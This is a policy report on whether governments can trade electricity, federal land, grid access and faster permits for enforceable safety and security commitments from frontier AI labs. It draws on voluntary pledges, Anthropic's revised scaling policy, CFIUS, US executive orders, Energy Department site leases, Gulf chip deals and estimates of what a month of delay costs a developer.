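# Tying energy, land and permits for AI data centers to enforceable safety commitments

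## What is exchanged, and what makes a commitment enforceable

Companies that train advanced AI models need a lot of electricity, land to build on and many official permits, and they need them quickly. Governments can supply or speed up all of these. In an infrastructure bargain for AI safety, a government helps a company with a data center, and in return the company accepts duties that reduce the danger its models pose. The help may be public land, energy, finance, access to the electric grid or faster permits. The companies concerned are frontier developers, or labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability.

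*The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes energy supply as a key lever over AI, because governments approve or restrict energy projects. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a lab could tell the government about the models it uses only in-house in exchange for access to energy and help with security. Whether such a trade is worth making depends on whether the government can hold the company to its side.

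### Why labs need power, land and permits

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that if every person on Earth did one calculation a second, training a frontier model would take about 400 million years. Labs finish training in a reasonable time by running hundreds of thousands of specialized chips at once. The final training run of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Labs use many times more computing on experiments and dead ends than on final runs.

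More chips at one site make it easier to train a more capable model, so the sites keep growing. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest single training runs will probably draw between 4,000 and 16,000 megawatts by 2030.

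If the seven-month doubling holds, the record will more than triple during a one-year delay in opening a lab's site. The largest sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Public bodies, or utilities that they regulate, control much of what a lab cannot speed up by itself.

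In the United States, no single body controls all the energy, land and permits a data center needs. Grid power comes through a utility, which must study whether its lines and substations can carry a new load as large as a city's, then build whatever is missing. State utility commissions oversee the utilities, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates interstate transmission, though most of Texas is on a separate grid largely outside its jurisdiction. A lab that generates its own electricity from gas needs an air permit, which a state or local agency usually issues under the federal Clean Air Act.

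County or city officials decide the zoning of private land, and neighbors can object. The Interior Department, the Energy Department and the military services can lease land they hold, usually after an environmental review. The Army Corps of Engineers reviews proposals to fill wetlands. A president can therefore help a lab by opening federal land and speeding up federal reviews, but cannot order a county to rezone farmland.

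### Safety obligations and security obligations

A safety obligation is a duty meant to prevent harm by a model. For example, a lab might have to test whether each new model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and hold back any model that can if its safeguards are too weak. A security obligation is a duty meant to prevent theft or sabotage of models, hardware or data. For example, a lab might have to keep its model weights on machines that only a short list of vetted staff can reach. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

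A lab will accept a fair amount of security for its own sake because theft hurts it as well as the public. If it holds back a finished model, it loses revenue and perhaps its competitive position. Security requirements are also easier to tie to a particular data center because they cover its doors, staff and network cables, whereas a lab can train the model that worries the government somewhere else.

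Labs also write more precisely about security. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, their published policies for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would get 74% on containment, which is mostly information security, and 40% on safeguards against misuse of a released model.

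A government can offer a lab help with the most demanding kind of security, which no lab can achieve alone, as well as electricity. Anthropic (2026) cites a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protecting against the top-priority operations of the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

### Five tests of an enforceable commitment

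Companies have promised both kinds of conduct many times. A promise is enforceable, in the sense that matters for a bargain, if it passes five tests:

1. It binds a named party.
2. The duty is specific enough that two honest readers would agree on whether the company had performed it.
3. Someone outside the company can check.
4. Breach has a cost.
5. The company cannot cancel or rewrite the commitment alone.

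A promise that fails any of these tests may still do some good, but the company will keep it only as long as it wants to.

The early record of voluntary promises is mixed. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from leading AI companies, including outside testing and the protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on public evidence that they had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

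That last figure probably overstates the neglect, since companies have good reason to keep quiet about their defenses and some of the eleven hardly build models, but outsiders could not check. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the design of the commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor what the companies did. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as completion.

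The promises made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were stronger on paper. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen initial signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds.

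The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), names the parties but does badly on the other tests. Each company sets its own thresholds, so it decides how specific its duty to halt is. The signatories promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They need only explain how, "if at all," outsiders take part. The commitments carry no penalty, and the companies describe them as voluntary and reserve the right to let their approaches "evolve," provided that they explain why in public.

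The companies that signed the Seoul promises were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. In November 2025, eight of the signatories, by then twenty, had still not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among those without one. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner, welcomed the promises when the companies made them and said in the same statement that they would "obviously" have to come with other regulatory measures.

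The safety frameworks that companies did publish have the same weakness. Stelling and colleagues scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies write that they "may consider" pausing development or will act "as appropriate," and executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's policy lets the company's leadership decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

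The companies also rewrite these documents at will. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside testers probe its safeguards; in its August version it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in one version and referred only to an "appropriate governance function" in the next. Stelling and colleagues note that they scored documents, not conduct, and that loose wording may suit a policy meant to help a company learn. Loose wording is a problem, though, when outsiders want to enforce the policy. California has since introduced fines of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own frameworks, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear, and the companies still write the frameworks.

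### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a given level of dangerous capability, the company would put stricter safeguards in place, and it would pause if it could not do so in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without the unilateral pause.

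The company gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. US policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states the underlying argument directly, which is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

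The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, mainly when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that are "not hard commitments." The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with a trust that oversees the company's mission. Anthropic had issued three more versions by the end of May.

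Opinions of the change differ. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund are milder in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They point out that a footnote to the old promise already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not have followed.

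Who is right hardly matters for the five tests. Anthropic was the named party and its rule was more specific than most, but its own board could change the rule by a vote, and did so before the higher levels applied.

A contract with a government would fix that defect but not the reasons behind it. Williams and Freund note that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since a burdensome duty would follow. A contractual duty to halt would create the same incentive, so someone other than the lab would have to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. A lab that halts alone also falls behind its rivals, whether it halts by choice or by contract, so it will sign only if they accept similar terms or if the government's help is valuable enough to compensate.

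### CFIUS as a comparison

The US government has long used one bargain designed to pass all five tests. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury Secretary, reviews foreign investments for national security risk. Its reviews cover deals that would give a foreigner control of an American business, some smaller stakes in firms with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and certain real estate purchases. Where CFIUS finds a risk, the statute allows it to "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce" conditions that reduce the risk (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It often does this through a mitigation agreement, a binding contract that a government agency then monitors. CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions at the end of 2025, according to the Congressional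 Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026).

CFIUS has the most bargaining power before a deal closes, when the buyer has committed itself and wants certainty. Clearance brings a "safe harbor," which means that the government will not normally reopen the deal, although a material breach of the agreement can forfeit that protection, as CFIUS explains in its annual report for 2025. Companies agree to conditions because a deal that skips review stays open to challenge indefinitely, and the president can order the buyer to sell. In 2025 CFIUS attached conditions to 25 deals, and in seven other cases the parties abandoned the deal because CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or because they refused its terms. Data center agreements are closely similar, since a private company in a hurry accepts continuing duties to get something from the government,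 which must then enforce them for years after its leverage has peaked. Few other programs have such a long record of enforcing duties like these.

The CFIUS record is a better guide to security obligations than to safety obligations, because CFIUS may consider only the national security risk that arises from the transaction itself. The ultimate threat in a CFIUS review is that the president will prohibit the deal, but two of the eleven such orders went unenforced. In one of those two cases, President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, and President Trump then allowed it with a national security agreement that gives the government some rights in the company.

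A larger difference is that a lab that rejects the government's terms loses only the government's help, whereas a foreign buyer that rejects CFIUS's terms may lose the whole deal, because the committee can recommend that the president block it. The lab can build on private land and buy its own gas turbines. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the developers of the largest AI campuses already intend to build and run their own off-grid power. The lab would still need permits, but mostly from state and county officials who are not part of the bargain.

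Labs would find it harder to move abroad than to another state, at least at full scale. Thirty gigawatts would take up about half of France's generating capacity and 90% of Britain's, according to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. But labs can go to states such as Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and less red tape. A buyer may accept CFIUS conditions that cost almost as much as the whole deal is worth to it, but a lab will do without infrastructure help if the conditions cost more than the help is worth.

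## Conditions that governments have attached to AI infrastructure so far

### Paying for security with energy

In early 2025 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposed that the US government create "Special Compute Zones," where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. A cluster is a group of linked computers that work on one job, such as training a model. Five gigawatts was about fifty times the power of the largest AI clusters at the time. The government would help finance new power plants and speed up permits. In return, it would require AI labs and computing firms to protect their technology against the most capable foreign hackers.

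The case for the trade rests on the claim that American labs are racing each other to build more powerful models, and a lab that spends enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind labs that spend less. Training a powerful model takes a great deal of capital and energy, but whoever steals one can run it fairly cheaply. A theft would harm national security and public safety as well as the lab, so each lab has reason to spend less on security than the public would want. The institute calls this a market failure. As evidence that labs underspend, it cites a 2024 RAND report, which concluded that protecting models against sophisticated attackers would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be."

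The institute chose energy as the incentive because it thinks quick access to energy is the most valuable thing the government can offer these companies. A lab that gets power sooner can pay for strong security and still keep up with its rivals.

The scheme protects the public only if most of the leading labs accept it. If only one signs, hackers can steal a comparable model from another. The shortages the institute described would push labs to accept. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030, and a new transmission line took ten years on average. But the developers of the largest campuses are still planning their own off-grid power, so labs could realistically refuse.

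Under the proposal, the government would also help with security, because private companies lack the expertise to stop the best attackers. Intelligence agencies would advise data center operators on threats, vet staff who handle sensitive hardware or data, track equipment shipments and stage test attacks. Companies would have to meet existing standards, which auditors can check. The institute lists the top level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, the "high" baseline for cloud services that hold sensitive government data, and several standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The institute concedes that these standards would not fully protect an AI data center, and it wants NIST to identify what is missing.

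Federal funding has carried security conditions before. Companies that took smart grid grants in 2009 had to adopt cybersecurity plans. Chip makers that took money under the CHIPS and Science Act had to certify that they would not expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China. The Commerce Department can recover the money if they break the conditions.

All the duties on the institute's list concern security, but the same reasoning applies to safety. Anthropic used that reasoning to explain why it dropped its promise to pause.

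### Executive Order 14141

President Biden had already ordered an exchange of this kind on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), instructed the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each, if possible, on land they managed. The departments were to invite bids by the end of March and announce winners by 30 June. The winners would lease the land, own the data centers they built there, and aim to run them at full capacity by the end of 2027.

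The leases were for "frontier AI data centers," which the order defined as those able to develop a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art. Biden was therefore offering land to the companies whose models most worried the government, and several of the conditions applied to those models.

Under section 4(e), each bidder would describe the frontier training it planned for the site and propose security measures, including rules on access for staff and materials. Section 4(g) listed sixteen criteria for the two secretaries to consider when choosing winners. The fourth was the bidder's safety and security measures, and the thirteenth was whether its management structure would ensure sound governance of the work. The rest included financing, wages, energy efficiency, electricity prices for other customers and effects on competition. The order gave the criteria no weights, so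 a bidder with a mediocre security plan and excellent financing could have won.

Section 4(h)(iv), the fourth of ten sets of terms for the leases, would have required companies to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. The standards had to protect model weights and any other property that a company developed, used or stored at the site or in the course of work there. On a natural reading, the clause would have still covered weights trained at the site after the company copied them to another data center, but not weights trained entirely elsewhere and never brought to the site.

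NIST and the AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body (now called CAISI), would choose the standards after consulting the defense, energy and intelligence chiefs. They would choose from those available at the time, which the Institute for Progress considered inadequate, but the AI Safety Institute was also supposed to write new security guidelines for training frontier models.

**Testing.** Under section 4(h)(v), companies that owned or operated a frontier data center on federal land would sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on models that companies developed, ran or stored at the site. The government would use this work to assess national security and other significant risks.

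This was the order's main safety obligation, but it was weak. A memorandum of understanding is usually not a binding contract. The order did not specify which tests a lab would undergo, how much access the testers would get, or whether testing had to come before release. It also did not require the lab to fix problems found in testing or to hold the model back. A lab could have signed the memorandum, shared a model some weeks after launch and still complied.

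Section 4(h)(vi) would have required companies to report information about the financing of the data center and the models that ran in it, to the extent the government needed it to judge national security risks. Companies would also have had to limit the role of any investor or participant whom the defense or energy secretary considered a risk. CFIUS deals with similar concerns, but it can review only foreign transactions. Under this clause, the government's power would have come from the lease and covered "any person," American or foreign.

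Under section 4(h)(vii), companies would work with the government to regularly assess the national security implications of models developed on federal sites. They would also commit to give agencies access to those models for national security work, on terms no worse than market rates. Regular assessments would demand more than a single memorandum, since they would continue as companies trained new models. However, the clause aimed as much to help the military and intelligence services use AI as to find dangers, and it required assessments only "as appropriate."

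Section 4(i) of the order required the defense secretary to issue regulations within a year setting stricter safeguards for computing hardware on military sites, including the high-impact federal standards for cloud services. The regulations would carry "appropriate penalties consistent with applicable authorities," and the secretary would review the regulations at least annually. The energy secretary would impose much the same rules on Energy Department sites, to the extent the law allowed. The order included penalties for failing to protect hardware but mentioned none for refusing to let the government test a model.

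The remaining lease terms were mostly about energy and industry. A company would have to buy enough new clean power to match its data center's consumption hour by hour, and pay the full cost of the project, including environmental reviews and rent at fair market value. It would also have to plan to offer spare computing capacity to startups, and either buy a share of its most advanced chips from American factories or plan how to start using American-made chips. In exchange, it would get a site and priority for federal permits. A lab that already had private land and a gas supply might well have found these terms unattractive. The Institute for Progress criticized the clean-power rule, the lack of a full plan for faster permits and the weakness of the security requirements.

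### Hedges, landlords and breach

The two secretaries had to include the lease terms in section 4(h) only as far as their legal powers allowed, and only where the terms were consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest. A secretary who thought that model testing would slow American companies in a race with China could have left testing out of the leases and still complied with the order.

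The order also bound the wrong party in some cases. The testing memorandum was for "non-Federal parties owning or operating" a data center, and the order defined non-Federal parties as companies with a contract under the site program. The order allowed one company to own the building, another to operate it and others to work there. Labs often rent computing from cloud companies. If a cloud company had leased the land and a lab had trained its models there, the cloud company would have signed the memorandum, even though the lab owned the models. The government could have closed this gap by requiring the leaseholder to pass the duties on to its tenants, but the order left that to the departments.

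The order did not provide for ending a lease, recovering a benefit or fining a company that broke its security or testing duties, though the departments might have written such remedies into the leases. Under the five tests of an enforceable commitment, the order named a party and planned for some outside checking, and a lease would have stopped a company from changing its duties alone. But the testing duty was too vague to enforce, and the consequences of a breach were left to be decided later.

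The departments never wrote those leases. President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, before the Energy Department had invited any bids. Such a quick reversal makes the government harder to trust in future agreements.

### Executive Order 14318

Trump replaced Biden's order with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which offers more help and sets hardly any conditions. It directs the commerce secretary to launch a program of financial support that could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what a project produces. Agencies are to look for ways to exempt projects from lengthy environmental review, and federal financial assistance that covers less than half of a project's cost will normally not trigger such a review. The Interior and Energy departments are to make suitable land available after consulting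 industry, and the defense secretary may lease land on military bases.

Under the order, a project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. The order covers data centers that run AI models as well as those that train them. A company that meets the investment or load threshold does not have to show that it has a security plan or that it lets the government test its models. The order refers to national security in general terms, such as the condition that financial support should be consistent with protecting it.

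The Institute for Progress had asked the Trump administration for a new order that fixed three faults in Biden's by speeding up permits, making room for natural gas and strengthening security requirements. Trump's order speeds up permits, drops the clean-power rule and lists gas turbines among the equipment it supports, but it contains no security requirements for labs. The labs therefore got much of what the institute had meant to offer in exchange for security commitments, without having to promise anything about their model weights.

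### What the Energy Department's sites require

The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025. On 24 July, the day after Trump's order, it chose four of them, all with a nuclear history, for private data centers and power plants. In the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the plan a step toward "the next Manhattan Project." The department then published a separate solicitation for each site. The following dates and acreage come from its own documents, Holland & Knight (2025) and Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*.

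| Site | Solicitation | Bids due | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | 8 September 2025 | 7 November 2025 | 44,000 acres |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 30 September 2025 | 1 December 2025 | About 245 acres |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 30 September 2025 | 6 December 2025 | Over 3,100 acres, of which the department expects to lease 250 to 450 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 4 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 | About 785 acres |

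The four solicitations have similar terms. Developers take the land as it is, pay to build and eventually dismantle everything on it, and arrange their own grid connections. They must add new power generation or work with a company that does. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the department judges bids on technological readiness, finances and plans for getting permits. The firm's account of the solicitations does not mention any condition on AI models.

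The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which covers Oak Ridge, requires a bidder to be an American entity under majority American ownership and control and to disclose the foreign connections of everyone taking part. The company must report any change in these facts during the lease within 15 business days. The department may also include lease clauses that require advance notice of new directors, debts to lenders from a "foreign country of concern," some licenses of technology to such a country, and equipment whose source code was written there. The department can demand changes, exclude a participant or end the lease, and the company cannot appeal the department's decision on the review.

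Security gets similar treatment. Each bidder submits a plan for cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks, and the department works with the winner to refine its plan using existing standards. Reviews and monitoring continue throughout the lease. If the department finds a risk, it may require further measures, and if a significant risk remains, it may end the lease. On paper, this arrangement passes more of the five tests than Biden's testing memorandum did, because the leaseholder is a named party, a government department checks its conduct, and the company can lose the site.

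However, the department gives security little weight when it chooses a winner. The most important factors are the return to the government and the bidder's finances. The project plan is tied for last, and the security plan is one of its 17 items, alongside the schedule, water use and the local workforce. The department also considers, as part of a more important factor, whether a bidder is willing to comply with the site's security requirements.

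None of the solicitation's general requirements or possible lease clauses deals with testing models or protecting weights. The possible clauses include a wildfire plan and a program to control invasive plants. A security plan could cover weights, since they could be stolen in a cyberattack, but the department does not require it to. The developer must eventually post a bond that the government can use to clear the site if the company fails to do so. The solicitation requires no similar bond for the security plan.

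Ordinary property terms could help a future administration attach conditions to AI models. A leaseholder needs the department's written approval to transfer or sublet the site, and bidders must explain who will use the data center. The department could refuse to approve a lab as a tenant unless it accepted testing or security duties. The department also reserves the right to add requirements that make the lease consistent with its policies, so a later policy on AI models could affect leases still under negotiation.

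The first named winner is Amentum, an engineering and services contractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, selected it for Savannah River on 20 July 2026. Amentum plans a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power. The NNSA (2026) announcement does not identify a lab that will use the computers. The choice of tenant matters because Amentum can promise to guard the building but has no frontier model of its own to submit for testing.

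The selection only lets Amentum begin negotiating a lease, more than seven months after bids closed. The project still needs permits, safety and security evaluations and other federal approvals. The government could still add terms covering AI models at this stage, before the company has spent heavily on the site.

Trump's order also covers military and Interior Department land. It told the defense secretary to lease base land competitively to support the department's energy, workforce and mission needs, subject to base security. For Interior's land, the order provides for consultation with industry and the Commerce Department on which companies should receive it, but sets no terms about their models.

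### Conditions on bills, water and jobs

Governments have been more willing to set conditions on the local costs of data centers. The main American example is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, in which large technology companies promised the Trump administration that they would supply or pay for their data centers' power so that household electricity bills would not rise to cover it. NNSA cites the pledge in its Savannah River announcement, where Amentum's power plant is supposed to meet the data center's needs without shifting costs to existing utility customers. The Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill in Congress, addresses the same problem.

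The pledge is voluntary, like the Biden and Seoul commitments, but its promises are easier to check. Utilities and state commissions already measure electricity use and decide who pays for new power lines. They can write a company's promise into a tariff or a supply contract, and customers will notice if their bills rise. No comparable group of regulators and customers monitors how companies protect model weights. A company can also satisfy a ratepayer condition by spending money, without changing what it trains or releases. Together, these two factors probably explain much of the difference in what governments ask for.

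In March 2026, Australia published expectations for data center developers that deal mainly with the national interest, clean energy, water, jobs, and support for local research and industry. A company could meet expectations like these and still release an unsafe model.

The United Kingdom's AI Growth Zones, launched in 2025, are closer to the bargain in this report because the government offers help with planning permission and access to power. The criteria for choosing zones include power, land and readiness to build, but frontier developers can use a zone without submitting their models for testing. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from leading labs under voluntary arrangements separate from the zones. The government therefore offers infrastructure help and has a capable testing body, but has not linked the two.

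### Stopping construction until safeguards exist

A 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of new AI data centers in the United States until Congress passed national safeguards on matters including AI safety, workers and electricity costs.

The bill would address two weaknesses of voluntary exchange. It would apply to every company, so a careful lab would not fall behind a domestic rival that refused the government's terms. It would also remove the option of building on private land with private turbines. Labs could still build abroad or get more out of their existing data centers, and foreign competitors would keep building.

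A moratorium is a poor way to change one company's conduct, though. A lab that let the government test all its models and guarded its weights well would face the same freeze as a careless one, and could not end it by promising more. The freeze would end only if Congress passed a set of safeguards, which it has so far failed to do. A licensing rule would still be compulsory, but it would give each company a reason to improve by letting it build once it had met stated conditions.

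### Chips for the Gulf

The United States has had more success obtaining security promises abroad, in exchange for access to AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, and the US government controls their export. According to the Institute for Progress, the government extended those controls to 43 more countries in 2023, many of them in the Middle East. Gulf states had cheap energy and huge investment funds, but they needed American permission to buy the best chips for their data centers.

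G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove its Chinese equipment as it sought closer ties with American firms. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The two companies signed a binding agreement on secure and responsible use of the technology, developed in consultation with the US and Emirati governments. The following month, after an interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, Reuters reported that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 for breaching the agreement and enforce them through arbitration in London.

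The arrangement passes most of the five tests. It names the parties, a breach can cost G42 money, and neither company can change its promise to the governments by editing a policy on its website. Its weakness is that much of the policing falls to Microsoft, which is also G42's investor and business partner and would lose money if a dispute ended the relationship.

The US government separately controls exports of AI chips through licenses. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the United Arab Emirates under licenses from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more in September. Later in November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, on condition that they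 met security and reporting requirements.

Because the chips arrive in batches, the department can refuse the next license if a buyer breaks the terms of the last one. A data center gets its land and main permits mostly at the start, so a government that wants the same leverage over a domestic lab would have to release its help in stages. The Gulf promises were mainly about security, such as keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands, and they do not show that a government could use the same method to make a lab delay a dangerous model.

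G42 accepted the terms because every supplier that could sell it comparable chips in large numbers was subject to American export rules. A lab in the United States, however, can get its electricity without federal help.

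## Working out what the help is worth to a developer

A government that wants conditions in return for power or land needs to know how much better its offer is than what a lab could arrange for itself. That depends mostly on how much time the offer saves.

### Why speed matters more than cheap electricity

Epoch AI estimates that a typical American data center with 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs and the price of the buildings and equipment spread over their useful lives. The model assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14% to the power it draws. On those assumptions, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. If the computing equipment lasts only three years, the total rises to about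 $13 billion a year and electricity's share falls below 5%.

Newer chips cost more, and electricity is still a smaller expense than hardware. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimates that a 1-gigawatt site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips will cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Foxconn expects electricity to cost $1.3 billion a year, more than twice what Epoch AI's assumptions imply. It expects the hardware's annual loss in value to be about six times the electricity bill.

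Because the hardware is so expensive, a developer cares more about how soon it can switch the hardware on than about the price of power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center in each of ten countries. The American one is worth about $10 billion over its life. Doubling the price of electricity would reduce that value by $441 million, and opening a year late would reduce it by $543 million. A developer should therefore be willing to pay twice the usual price for power if that gets the site running a year sooner.

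A 100-megawatt site at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month, and a delay postpones that income. Meanwhile, the money already spent on construction earns nothing, and interest on any loans builds up. A lab that uses the site to develop models also trains its next one later, and may lose customers to a rival that releases one sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that they relied mainly on public data and that the trends are more reliable than any single figure. Their 100-megawatt site is also too small to train frontier models.

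Power is a small part of a data center's cost, so promising to pay for it costs a developer relatively little. Axios' *When (any) price is right* (2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that power costs equal at most 7.6% of a data center's capital spending, and uses this to explain technology companies' pledges to pay for their own power.

Labs have mainly asked for help that saves time. In *Build AI in America* (2025), Anthropic asked the government to lease out military and Energy Department land, speed up environmental reviews and use federal powers to get transmission lines built without lengthy state reviews. It also suggested that the government could order utilities to connect a project to the grid where national security required it.

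### What a lab should accept

A developer will accept conditions only if the extra value of the help over its best alternative exceeds the cost of meeting them. Comparing the help with doing nothing makes it easy to overvalue.

A hypothetical campus has $30 billion worth of chips, which the lab writes off evenly over 60 months, so each month the chips sit idle costs the lab $500 million. The government offers a grid connection that would open the campus six months sooner than the normal queue, which is worth $3 billion. The lab could instead spend an extra $500 million on gas turbines, which would save four of those months, worth $2 billion, for a net gain of $1.5 billion. The government's help is therefore worth only $1.5 billion more than the turbines, and the lab should refuse any conditions that cost more than that.

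Equivalently, the help is worth the value of a month times the number of months it saves over the outside option, plus any extra cost the lab avoids by not using that option. For the hypothetical campus, that is two months at $500 million each plus $500 million for the turbines, or $1.5 billion.

Real figures for 2026 give a somewhat higher value for a month. Foxconn's depreciation estimate comes to about $650 million a month for a 1-gigawatt site. Epoch AI's yearly cost, excluding electricity, comes to about $660 million a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a six-month delay costs a 100-megawatt site $353 million, which would be about $590 million a month if scaled up to 1 gigawatt.

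The close agreement between these estimates is surprising, since they measure different losses. Depreciation counts as a loss from delay only if the lab has already bought the chips. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a lab that learns of a delay early may be able to postpone them. The Carnegie figure instead measures delayed income.

The loss could be much larger for a lab that sells access to its own models. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion a year this way, or about $8 billion a month, with gross margins above 90%. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry, and assumes that customers will buy everything the site can produce. Nine months earlier, another SemiAnalysis article, *How AI Labs Are Solving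 the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), put the income from an AI cloud, which rents out computing, at $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year. A month may therefore be worth several times more to the lab than to the company that owns the building.

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid 1-gigawatt data center would cost about $5 billion. A lab could save at most that much by getting a grid connection instead, because it can keep its turbines as backup once the grid arrives, and utilities increasingly make large customers pay for new generation.

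The table applies the formula to a 1-gigawatt site, using Foxconn's figure for the value of a month. The number of months depends on the site, so the second and third rows use the two-month advantage from the hypothetical campus.

| Offer | Value of a month | Months gained over the outside option | Power plant cost avoided | Worth to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical campus: fast grid connection | $500 million | 2 | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
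| 1-gigawatt site: fast grid connection | $650 million | 2 | Up to $5 billion | Up to $6.3 billion |
| 1-gigawatt site: federal land without power | $650 million | 2 | None | $1.3 billion |
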